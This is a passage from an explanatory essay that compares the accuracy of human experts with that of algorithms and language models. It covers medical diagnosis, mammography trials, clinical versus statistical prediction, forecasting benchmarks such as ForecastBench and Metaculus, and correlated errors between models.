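Phillips and colleagues also averaged the judgements of one examiner and the best program, which gave a median score of 100%, better than averaging the judgements of two examiners. This suggests that different pairs were difficult for the program and for the examiners, because averaging helps little when two judges struggle with the same faces, however accurate each judge is.

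Because the test was so small, even a judge who got all 20 pairs right might have a true error rate of up to 14%. The examiners also had months to finish and could use their usual tools. Those conditions are fair for testing their profession, but they make the comparison with the students unfair.

Those programs are now old. In 2018, NIST reported that the best program failed to find the right person in 0.2% of searches of a database of more than 12 million people, down from 4% in 2014, and programs have improved since. In 2019, NIST found that many programs produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for some demographic groups as for others. As with bullets, an overall error rate can therefore be badly wrong for a particular case.

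NIST's 0.2% cannot be compared with the examiners' 93% because the programs NIST tested searched a large database of police photographs, mostly of cooperative subjects, while the examiners judged 20 pairs that researchers had chosen to be difficult. Measuring how far today's programs have overtaken face examiners would require testing both on the same new photographs, with many more than 20 pairs.

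## What tests of medical diagnosis have found, for doctors and for machines

A radiologist who reads a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, has to decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, 28 radiologists read the same 200 mammograms. The share of cancers they caught ranged from 63% to 97%. Their specificity, the share of women without cancer whom they correctly cleared, varied even more, from 34% to 85%. Radiologists who did not routinely read mammograms caught as many cancers as those who did but raised more false alarms.

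About 30 of those 200 women had cancer, while ordinary screening finds it in fewer than one woman in a hundred, so the radiologists may have recalled more women than they would at work. Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* by using real decisions from the English screening service. Two readers had judged each mammogram without knowing each other's answers. For women who had been screened before, they agreed 97.2% of the time.

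Much of this agreement could arise by chance, because readers recall so few women that two people picking at random, at the same rates, would agree about 92.8% of the time. Of the 16,208 women whom at least one reader wanted to recall, both readers wanted to recall only 7,488, or 46%.

Because readers differ, a second one is useful. Across all the women in the study, 6,856 had a cancer that doctors found at that screening, before the next one or at the next one. The first reader wanted to recall 3,513 of them, and the second reader picked out another 418. (Some of the cancers that both readers passed over were probably not visible yet.)

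### When pathologists disagree

If a recalled woman has a suspicious lump, a pathologist examines a sample of it under a microscope. Researchers usually treat the pathologist's diagnosis as the ground truth for the mammogram. *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015) tested how reliable that diagnosis is. In the study, 115 American pathologists diagnosed 60 biopsies each, and their answers were compared with those of three leading specialists. The specialists had judged every biopsy separately and then settled their disagreements in meetings.

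| Reference diagnosis | Pathologists who agreed with it | Specialists who had agreed with it before the meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 87% | 91% |
| Atypia (abnormal cells that raise the risk of cancer) | 48% | 80% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ (cancer cells still inside the milk ducts) | 84% | 97% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 97% |

Overall, the pathologists matched the specialists' reference diagnosis 75.3% of the time. They rarely missed an invasive cancer, but they agreed with the specialists on fewer than half of the atypia cases, where a wrong diagnosis can lead to needless surgery or too little monitoring.

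Some of these disagreements may have been the specialists' mistakes. Elmore and colleagues concede that there is no evidence that the specialists' diagnoses predict patients' outcomes any better than the other pathologists' do. The other pathologists also had only one slide per case and could not ask for a second opinion. Second opinions would have helped, because these pathologists had some idea of when they were likely to be wrong. They matched the reference in 79% of the diagnoses they felt more confident about and in 60% of the others.

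The 75.3% agreement rate also depends on the mix of cases. Atypia made up 30% of the test cases but only 4% to 10% of ordinary biopsies. When Elmore's group later adjusted for this difference, disagreement fell from about 25% to about 8%, according to the trade publication G2 Intelligence.

### Errors that doctors seldom hear about

An autopsy can reveal a disease that the patient's doctors missed. *Changes in rates of autopsy-detected diagnostic errors over time* (Shojania, Burton and McDonald, 2003) reviewed 53 sets of autopsies from 1966 to 2002. In the median set, 23.5% of autopsies revealed a missed diagnosis involving a main cause of death, and 9.0% revealed an error that had probably affected the outcome.

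AHRQ PSNet's *Autopsy Revelation* describes a common objection from doctors, that hospitals choose the most puzzling deaths for autopsy. The objection is fair, and one way to check it is to look at hospitals that autopsy a large share of their dead. *Comparison of antemortem clinical diagnosis and post-mortem findings* covers an intensive care unit where 53.3% of deaths led to an autopsy. Of those autopsies, 23.1% contradicted the doctors' diagnosis in some way. Only 2.3% revealed a missed diagnosis of the most serious class, which *The medical autopsy as quality assurance tool in clinical medicine* defines as one that would have changed the treatment and might have affected survival. An error rate from autopsies can therefore vary tenfold depending on which errors the researchers count.

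Researchers can also look for errors in patients' records. A 2024 study by Andrew Auerbach and colleagues took a random sample of nearly 2,500 American hospital patients who had died or gone to intensive care. It found that 23% had experienced a diagnostic error and 18% had been harmed by one, according to Axios' *Patients are hurt by diagnostic errors more often than you think* (2024). Jeffrey Schnipper, a researcher at Brigham and Women's Hospital, warned that the study does not give the overall error rate in hospitals, because it included only patients who had done badly. HealthDay's *One in 14 Hospitalized Patients Face Harmful Diagnostic Errors* (2024) reports on another study that year, which estimated that harmful diagnostic errors affect about one in 14 general medical patients in hospital.

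These are averages for whole hospitals. Individual doctors rarely learn their own error rates, and autopsies, one source of feedback, have become less common. In Germany, the autopsy rate fell from almost 60% in the 1960s to about 10% in the early 2000s, according to *Discrepancies between clinical diagnosis and hospital autopsy*. A patient whose doctor missed a diagnosis may also go to another hospital, and the first doctor may never hear about the mistake. Elmore and colleagues offered the pathologists in their study a comparison of their answers with the reference diagnoses as part of the reward for participating.

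Breast screening in Britain is an exception. Its readers take a test called PERFORMS, which comes in sets of 60 difficult mammograms with known answers. Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham gave two of these sets to a commercial program and compared it with 552 readers, about two-thirds of those in the screening service. RSNA's *AI Performs Comparably to Human Readers of Mammograms* (2023) reports that the readers had an average sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 76%, while the program had 91% and 77%.

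This is about as close as anyone has come to validating people and a program in the same way. But the program's figures depend on cut-offs the researchers chose to match the average reader on these same mammograms. At the cut-off its maker recommends, the program found 84% of the cancers. A hospital buying the program would have to know which cut-off it uses. Chen's group suggests using tests like PERFORMS to monitor programs regularly, as the service already does with people, according to AuntMinnie's *AI on par with breast radiologists for reading test cases* (2023).

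### Language models on written cases and old records

A mammography program answers one question about one kind of image, whereas language models can attempt most of the thinking that a doctor does, from questioning the patient to planning treatment. Researchers have tested language models on written or acted cases, on the records of past patients, and in the care of new patients, whose progress they then followed. Most of the evidence comes from written or acted cases.

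*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) collects the main comparisons with doctors. These are some of its figures:

| Task and model | Doctors | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing six written cases (GPT-4) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Managing five written cases (GPT-4) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Naming the disease within ten guesses in 302 published cases (a version of PaLM 2) | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
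| Naming the disease first after a text chat with an actor (a version of PaLM 2) | 66% | not tested | 78% |
| Second opinion on 76 real emergency patients, from their records (o1) | 55.3% | not tested | 67.1% |
| Diagnosing 311 emergency patients from their records (GPT-4o and o1-preview) | 78.1% | not tested | 87.8% |

The models beat the doctors on every task. These are also old models, so today's would probably do better still.

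The doctors often worked at a disadvantage, though. Those who talked to actors had to do so by typing, which they were not used to. In another study, a Microsoft system solved difficult cases about four times as often as doctors did, but the doctors could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet. That is a fair test of what doctors know, but a hospital choosing between the system and its current practice needs to know how doctors do with their usual help.

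Written cases also leave out the work of finding the relevant facts, because whoever writes the case has already found them and dropped most of the irrelevant ones. A patient in a clinic may forget a symptom, mention five others that don't matter, or describe the important one badly. Doctors spend much of their time sorting this out, and a score on a written case gives little idea of how well a doctor or a model does it.

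Real records are messier, but they may be shaped by the final diagnosis. For the 311 emergency patients, the models and the doctors questioned a simulated patient, whose answers came from the summary written when the real patient left hospital. By then, the hospital had made its diagnosis, and whoever wrote the summary may have chosen details that fitted it. That would make the cases easier for both the models and the doctors, so it would not necessarily favour the models. But it makes 87.8% a poor guide to how the models would do with a patient who has just arrived.

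An average score can also hide dangerous answers. In a test called NOHARM, 31 language models advised on 100 real cases that family doctors had sent to specialists. In 22.2% of the cases, the worst model gave advice that could have caused severe harm. A model's safety score was only moderately related to its scores on other medical tests, so a hospital could not have reliably used those scores to pick out the safe models.

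### Trials with patients

The 2018 trial of the eye-screening program IDx-DR was an early test on new patients instead of stored photographs. To succeed, the program had to reach minimum scores that Abràmoff and his colleagues had set in advance, rather than beat a group of doctors. The trial did not follow patients to find out whether the screening saved anyone's sight.

The largest trial to follow patients afterwards is MASAI, a Swedish trial of mammography. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report its main result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, a program gave each mammogram a risk score to determine whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for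 them.

The main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Counting them avoids relying on anyone's opinion of the image. The group with the program had 82 interval cancers (1.55 per 1,000 women), and the control group had 93 (1.76 per 1,000).

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* described this as "fewer missed cancer cases". The count was lower, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had planned the trial to show only that the program would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and it narrowly succeeded, since 1.18 is below 1.20. That result, together with a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading work, is a good reason to use the program even if it prevents no interval cancers.

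The sensitivity results were more impressive. Screening caught 80.5% of the cancers in the group with the program and 73.8% in the control group, with a specificity of 98.5% in both. But sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening caught, so it rises whenever screening finds more cancers, even if finding them helps no one. The published figures imply that screening found about 76 more cancers in the group with the program, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Many of the remaining extra cancers may be ones that the next screening would have found, when they were harder to treat, and some might never have caused trouble. The gain was in invasive cancers, which makes earlier detection the more likely explanation, but it will take longer to find out whether fewer women die.

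Topol (2026), in *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, considers image reading AI's most significant contribution to medicine so far, based on randomised trials like this one. There is much less evidence of this kind for language models. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, Ranji reports on a trial in Kenyan primary care clinics in which a language model advised the clinicians. The clinicians wrote better records of their diagnoses and treatment plans, but treatment failed just as often, so scoring only the records would have made the model look successful.

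### When the pair does worse than the program

MASAI tested radiologists working with a program but had no group in which the program worked alone, so it cannot show what the radiologists added. Three of the comparisons in the table above tested both the model alone and doctors using it, and the doctors did not outperform the model in any of them. The gap was largest for the six written cases, where GPT-4 scored 92% and doctors using it scored 76%, barely more than doctors without it.

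Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI, at least 20 of them in medicine. The combination did better than the people alone when the people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies likewise found that doctors with AI did not outperform the AI alone.

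A doctor who checks a program's answers can make the final diagnoses less accurate. Suppose a program is right in 92 of 100 cases, and a doctor checks every answer. The doctor corrects half of the eight mistakes, which gains four cases, but also replaces a tenth of the right answers with wrong ones, which loses about nine. Together they are right in about 87 cases. A more accurate program leaves the doctor fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to change by mistake.

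In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and three co-authors drew a radical conclusion from this evidence in the medical journal JAMA. Their essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, argues that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at questioning patients, diagnosis, choosing tests, prescribing treatment according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen, because AI is improving quickly while doctors who rely on it may lose their skills. Once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, they argue, having a doctor correct its errors will probably make care worse. They think autonomous AI will be ready for some of this work by 2030. (Emanuel does not want it unregulated, and has co-written a proposal for a licensing system like the one for doctors, as Axios reported.)

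The American Medical Association disagrees. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that doctors have to stay involved, and he doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. Patients may well feel that way, but their preference doesn't answer the claim that they would be safer with the model.

Ranji's objection is more serious. He notes that much of the evidence comes from simulated patients, and that many of the studies measure steps in care, such as making a diagnosis or following a guideline, rather than whether patients get better. Hospitals have learned over decades that improving such steps does not always help patients, and the Kenyan trial is a recent example. Emanuel and his co-authors concede that most of their evidence is simulated. They also cite a few studies in which doctors did as well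 as AI or better, including on cases with unusual features. One trial with real patients does support their position. People with diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI system reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 under standard care. But adjusting a dose is a narrower task than diagnosis and easier to check. Two of the four authors also have a financial interest in the answer. Neal Khosla runs the health company Curai, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI.

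The simulated evidence shows that having a doctor check a program's diagnosis does not guarantee safety. It is weaker support for removing the doctor, because a simulation gives the doctor and the program the same information. Medical Economics compares medicine with chess, where programs now play better alone than with a human partner. But a chess program has complete information about the board, while a doctor at the bedside may notice something that nobody has entered into the computer.

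### Testing whether doctors know something the program does not

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduces a way to test whether doctors have useful information that the program lacks. The test uses only patients the program cannot tell apart. Comparing the accuracy of doctors and the program isn't enough, because doctors can have useful extra information and still make worse decisions overall if they use the rest of the information badly.

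Alur and colleagues used the records of 3,617 people who had come to emergency departments with bleeding in the gut. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each person or send them home. A standard checklist, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, helps with this decision by adding up points for nine items, such as blood pressure, pulse and fainting. The researchers counted an admission as right if the patient then needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and sending someone home as wrong if the patient died or had to come back within 30 days.

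| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients chosen by doctors | 86% | 99% | 24% | 55% |
| Everyone scoring above 1 | 80% | 98% | 33% | 60% |
| Everyone scoring above 7 | 40% | 73% | 84% | 79% |

The third rule is the most accurate, but no hospital would want it, because it would send home more than a quarter of the people in danger. The second rule is competitive with the doctors. It misses slightly more dangerous cases but admits fewer people who don't need a bed. From this table alone, a hospital might decide to base admissions on the checklist.

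The test takes pairs of patients who match on all nine items. If the doctors know nothing useful beyond those items, then

probability of a bad outcome, given the nine items and the doctor's decision = probability of a bad outcome, given the nine items alone.

In that case, a doctor who admits one of two matching patients and sends the other home chooses the right one only by luck. Swapping the two decisions should improve the results about as often as it worsens them.

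Alur and colleagues formed 1,000 pairs of patients whose checklist answers matched exactly, then tested what would happen if the doctors' decisions were swapped within each pair. In most pairs the swap made no difference, usually because the doctors had admitted both patients. It would have changed the results in 44 pairs, and made them worse in 42 of those. If the doctors had been guessing, they would have done this well about once in 18 billion attempts, so they were almost certainly using information that the checklist leaves out. One candidate is whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make bleeding worse. This may not be in the patient's record, but a doctor can find out by asking the patient.

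The result is limited because a doctor's decision may affect the outcome used to judge it, as Alur and colleagues acknowledge. A patient admitted to hospital is more likely to get urgent treatment than one sent home with the same bleeding, and that treatment then counts as proof that the doctor was right to admit them. A separate specialist usually decided on the treatment, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The test also compared doctors with only nine items on a checklist. A language model that could read the whole record and ask the patient about blood thinners might leave doctors with much less to add, but measuring how much less would require repeating the test with that model.

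Few patients match exactly when the input is an image, so *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) extends the idea to groups of patients. The method sorts patients into groups within which no program of a chosen type can tell who is ill, then checks whether doctors can. On chest X-rays, the programs matched or beat the doctors on average, but the doctors' judgement improved the predictions for one group, nearly 30% of all patients. Because the method identifies these patients in advance, a hospital could ask for a doctor's opinion only on them and use the program's answer for everyone else. This would avoid most of the cases where a doctor changes a program's right answer to a wrong one, which make doctors and programs together do worse than programs alone.

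## What tests of expert prediction have found

In the 1940s, the psychologist Theodore Sarbin asked counsellors at the University of Minnesota to predict new students' grades. The counsellors interviewed the students and read their records and test results. A formula that used only each student's rank at school and score on one aptitude test predicted the grades at least as well.

Paul Meehl, another Minnesota psychologist, collected about 20 comparisons of this kind in a 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Some were about which prisoners would break parole, and others about which psychiatric patients would recover. Meehl wanted to know how best to combine information once someone has gathered it. A clinician weighs the facts of each case mentally, while a formula multiplies each fact by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The formulas won or tied in nearly every comparison,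 although psychologists had thought of them as a minimum standard that a good clinician would easily beat.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians. Formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In more than half of the studies, clinicians did about as well as the formula or better. This result is weaker than people often take from this research, but formulas cost much less than a clinician's time, which is a reason to use them even when the two are about equally accurate. Clinicians did relatively worse when they had information from an interview.

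### Replacing experts with copies of themselves

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, found that a formula fitted only to an expert's judgments can predict better than the expert. In his data, 29 clinical psychologists had used 11 scores from a personality questionnaire to judge whether doctors would later diagnose each of 861 psychiatric patients with a psychosis or a neurosis, a milder disorder. For each psychologist, Goldberg made a formula by weighting the 11 scores to match that person's judgments as closely as possible. He didn't use the patients' diagnoses to set the weights, yet 26 of the 29 formulas predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologists they were based on.

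The usual explanation is that the formula removes inconsistency. Suppose a psychologist's normal way of weighing the scores picks out the sicker of two patients 80% of the time. For one pair, it would give patient A 60 points and patient B 50. But tiredness and other distractions randomly add 10 points to each rating or subtract 10 from it, which gives four equally likely results:

| Change to A | Change to B | Ratings | Order |
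|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | +10 | 70 and 60 | Unchanged |
| +10 | −10 | 70 and 40 | Unchanged |
| −10 | +10 | 50 and 60 | Reversed |
| −10 | −10 | 50 and 40 | Unchanged |

A quarter of the time, the psychologist reverses the order that their own method implies for the two patients. If every pair were this close, the psychologist would be right in 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20% = 65% of pairs, while a formula with their normal weights would be right in 80%.

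Consistency helps only if the normal method is better than chance. If that method picked the sicker patient 40% of the time, the random changes would raise the psychologist's accuracy to 45%, and the formula would do worse. A formula also leaves out good reasons for making an exception. Meehl imagined one that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema on a particular evening. Anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should disregard the formula.

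In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes doubted that these formulas worked by preserving the expert's skill at weighing the evidence. He and Bernard Corrigan put all the facts on a common scale and gave them random weights, deciding in advance only whether each fact should raise or lower the prediction. They also tried equal weights. The table shows the correlation between each kind of prediction and the outcome, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. For the last column, researchers fitted the weights to known outcomes and tested them on other cases.

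| Task | Human judges | Copies of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

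Random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights, or better, so the judges seem to have had little useful knowledge of how much each fact mattered. Equal weights did better still, and in the three student tasks they even beat the fitted weights, probably because small samples give unreliable weights. Dawes estimated that fitting weights properly takes at least 15 to 20 cases for each fact. The studies of grades had 90 students and 10 facts. Goldberg's study had 861 patients and 11 scores, and the fitted weights were clearly best there.

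Dawes thought experts were still needed to identify which facts matter and in which direction. He thought people were good at this but bad at combining the facts. In a study by Hillel Einhorn, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw and rated the overall severity. The ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the doctors' detailed observations did. A test that scored only the overall ratings would have missed the doctors' skill at observing.

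Critics suggested that better experts would beat the formulas. Dawes replied that only 5 of Goldberg's 29 psychologists beat a formula with equal weights, and none beat the fitted formula. He knew of one published study in which copies, which are formulas fitted to experts' own judgments, did not beat the experts. In that study, 43 bank loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers classified about 74% of the firms correctly, and their copies about 72%. However, when Goldberg rescaled the financial figures, most of the copies beat the officers. Predictions based only on the ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities were correct for about 80% of the firms.

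### Political experts and weather forecasters

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected political analysts disagreed about where the Cold War was heading, though all of them could defend their views. He asked 284 experts for checkable predictions and spent about two decades collecting them and waiting for the outcomes. He reported in a 2005 book that the experts did little better than chance and worse than simple rules that assumed recent trends would continue. About 15% of the events they had called impossible happened, and about a quarter of the events they had called certain did not.

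Some people do much better. Between 2011 and 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence services ran forecasting tournaments with questions about world events. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers recruited thousands of volunteers and each year gave the most accurate 2% the name "superforecasters". With thousands of entrants, some would reach the top 2% by luck, so the next year's results were a better test of skill. About 70% of superforecasters stayed in the top 2%, compared with the 2% that luck alone would predict. (Tetlock and Mellers had also put them in teams with one another, which improved their forecasts.)

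American weather forecasters have published probabilities of rain since the 1960s. In 1977, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that forecasters in Chicago were very well calibrated (their probabilities closely matched how often it rained). The forecasters had computer forecasts to work from, so their calibration was partly due to the computers.

In 2009, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein explained why experts judge well in some fields and badly in others. Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgement, while Klein had studied the skill of people such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree, but both concluded that people develop reliable intuition only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for some signs to predict what will happen, and people must have enough practice and feedback to learn those signs. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether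 it rained, and similar weather comes back every year, whereas a political expert may wait ten years to learn whether a government has fallen, and there may never be another case like it. Kahneman and Klein also warned that experts' confidence is a poor guide to whether they have met these conditions.

Algorithms, like experts, can only predict events that follow some pattern. But they can use patterns too weak for a person to notice, which is one reason formulas do well at tasks where experts do badly. Algorithms also don't need prompt feedback, and Dawes's equal-weight formulas used none. People learn best when they find out the result while they still remember the case, whereas a network can learn just as well from outcomes recorded ten years later.

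Meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions doesn't guarantee that a person or program is reliable. The networks that detected Covid-19 from text printed on X-rays had a regular pattern to learn and a correct label for every image, but the pattern had nothing to do with the disease. The conditions are therefore most useful when there is no record of past accuracy. A good record on similar cases is better evidence than the conditions under which the person or program learned.

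### Predicting who will reoffend

COMPAS is a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid gave people recruited online short descriptions of real defendants from Florida, including their age, sex and criminal record, and asked them to predict whether each defendant would be arrested again within two years. The participants were right about 62% of the time on average, and the majority vote of 20 people was right 67% of the time. COMPAS was right 65% of the time for the same defendants. A formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions did about as well as the majority vote.

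These results suggested that courts were paying for a program that predicted no better than a group of untrained strangers. But Dressel and Farid had told participants after each answer whether they were right. Judges, by contrast, may wait years to learn what happened to a defendant, if they ever do, and as in the bail study, they can't see what a jailed defendant would have done.

Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 and got nearly the same result under the original conditions. They then removed the feedback, tried three other sets of defendants and gave some participants more of the information a court would have. Algorithms beat people on all three sets, and the gap was especially large without feedback. Algorithms also did better when both had the fuller information.

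In the most striking result, participants who predicted violent crime without feedback were right about 60% of the time, while the algorithm was right almost 90% of the time. But only about 11% of the defendants were arrested for a violent crime, so answering "no" every time would have been right about 89% of the time. The participants did badly mainly because they expected far too much violence. Feedback can correct this quickly by showing people how rare such arrests are, even if they learn nothing about which defendants are dangerous.

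Lin's study came closer to court conditions than Dressel and Farid's, so it is better evidence about whether courts should use such programs. Neither study tested judges, though, and a judge who has seen thousands of defendants may have a better idea than the participants of how rare violent reoffending is.

### AI systems against the best human forecasters

Language models can answer the same questions about world events as Tetlock's forecasters. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a regularly updated test of this, and at first expert forecasters clearly beat the best model. In a later update, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported Brier scores (the average squared error of the probabilities) of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters. At the rate models were improving, the institute expected them to match superforecasters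 in late 2026.

They seem to have done so slightly sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, found no statistically significant difference between superforecasters and the best AI systems. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models.

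In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) gives more recent figures on ForecastBench's scale, where 100 is perfect and answering "50%" every time scores 50. Superforecasters scored 68.9, the best AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. Language models without special adaptation scored just over 61. Someone who gave a 68.9% chance to each of a series of events that all happened would score 68.9, so even the best forecasters are far from perfect.

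The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, while the AI systems answered different ones in 2026. The institute adjusts for the questions' difficulty but says this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, adds in *Not So Fast* that the 2024 group worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although superforecasters normally do better in teams. The company has a financial interest, but its objection is sound because a customer would be paying for the team's forecast.

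Good Judgment also suspects that some AI systems mostly copy the prices on prediction markets, where people bet on events. A price of 70 cents for a bet that pays a dollar implies a probability of about 70%. ForecastBench supplies these prices with some of its questions, and one earlier model's forecasts followed them almost exactly. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared each forecaster's results with the price it had been given. Among the forecasters with enough results to test, 442 did worse than the price, and none did reliably better. The superforecasters' median forecast did not beat the price either. An AI system could therefore match the superforecasters on these questions by copying the market, and a high score is weak evidence that either used independent judgement.

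Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids the outdated comparison by giving people and AI systems the same questions at the same time and hiding the people's forecasts from the AI systems. It combines the forecasts of ten professional forecasters into one team and those of the ten best AI systems into another. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the AI team's average score per question against the professionals, where a negative score means that the AI team did worse:

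| Tournament | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Neither of the 2026 differences is statistically significant, but the teams may still differ. The spring result, based on 99 questions, is compatible with anything from a 4.9-point lead for the professionals to a 2.4-point lead for the AI systems. Individually, nine of the ten professionals beat every AI system in spring, but only four did in summer.

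*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in a separate Metaculus competition, open to everyone, in August 2026. De Neufville works with a company that makes one such system. The best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best people on short-term questions about public events, but their accuracy on other kinds of question is less clear. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

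### Waiting for the answers

All these tests use questions that nobody could answer when the forecasters made their predictions, so no answers could have leaked. Testing a model on past events gives results much faster, but it is hard to keep the model from learning what happened. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes one system that scored 0.108 on past questions, slightly better than the superforecasters' 0.111. Its developers found that 1.65% of its search results leaked information from after the forecast date. The system's lead was so narrow that even a few leaked answers could have changed the ranking. The developers also tested it on 64 questions about the future, too few to tell whether it was better or worse than the market.

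ForecastBench waits 50 days before adding a system to its main ranking, though it publishes preliminary results after about ten. Metaculus published its spring results in September, more than four months after the tournament ended. Such delays favour short-term questions, so the results provide little evidence about forecasts several years ahead. For example, a forecast of who will be president of Russia at the end of 2030 cannot be scored until then. The person who made it may still be forecasting, but the developer of an AI system that made the same forecast will probably have replaced that system several times.

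## From tested cases to the next case

A retinal program that was right about 95% of 10,000 test photographs may have a quite different chance of being right about the next patient. For example, if a tenth of the photographs were blurred, the program could have reached 95% by being right about 99% of the clear ones and 59% of the blurred ones. For a patient whose cataract blurs the photograph, 59% would then be the better estimate.

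Testers can report results for blurred photographs separately, but each patient also has a particular age and medical history and is photographed with a particular clinic's camera. Each added detail leaves fewer tested cases to compare with. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains that some methods can guarantee, without assumptions about the data, that a predicted range contains the right answer for, say, 90% of patients on average. Without such assumptions, no method can guarantee exactly this for each individual. Relying on a doctor's record also requires assumptions, but these can fail in different ways for people and for programs.

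### Second opinions from people and from copies

A study of examiners measures the average error rate of a group. In the 2025 fingerprint study, one participant made most of the false identifications, so the average was too high for nearly everyone else and much too low for that person. Unaltered copies of a program all have the same error rate, so a test result is easier to apply, but a second copy is useless as a check on the first.

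Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two readers make the same error:

chance that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the readers' error rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated. Suppose 1,000 women have breast cancer, and each reader misses 10% of the cancers.

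| Second reader | ρ | Cancers both readers miss |
|---|---|---|
| Makes unrelated errors | 0 | 10 |
| Shares some of the first reader's errors | 0.3 | 37 |
| Is a copy of the first reader | 1 | 100 |

A language model can answer the same question differently on a second run, so running it twice may catch a few errors. Checking with another company's model should catch more, but often not many more. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if wrong answers were picked at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors.

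Larger panels have the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but a popular wrong answer often won the vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine models carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones.

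Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing models from different families doesn't reliably prevent shared errors. They had 15 models classify statements as true or false, and used two methods to read the classifications from the models' internal states. With one method, pairing different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models classified as true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other method, that share rose slightly. A less similar second model can also be less accurate, which cancels the benefit.

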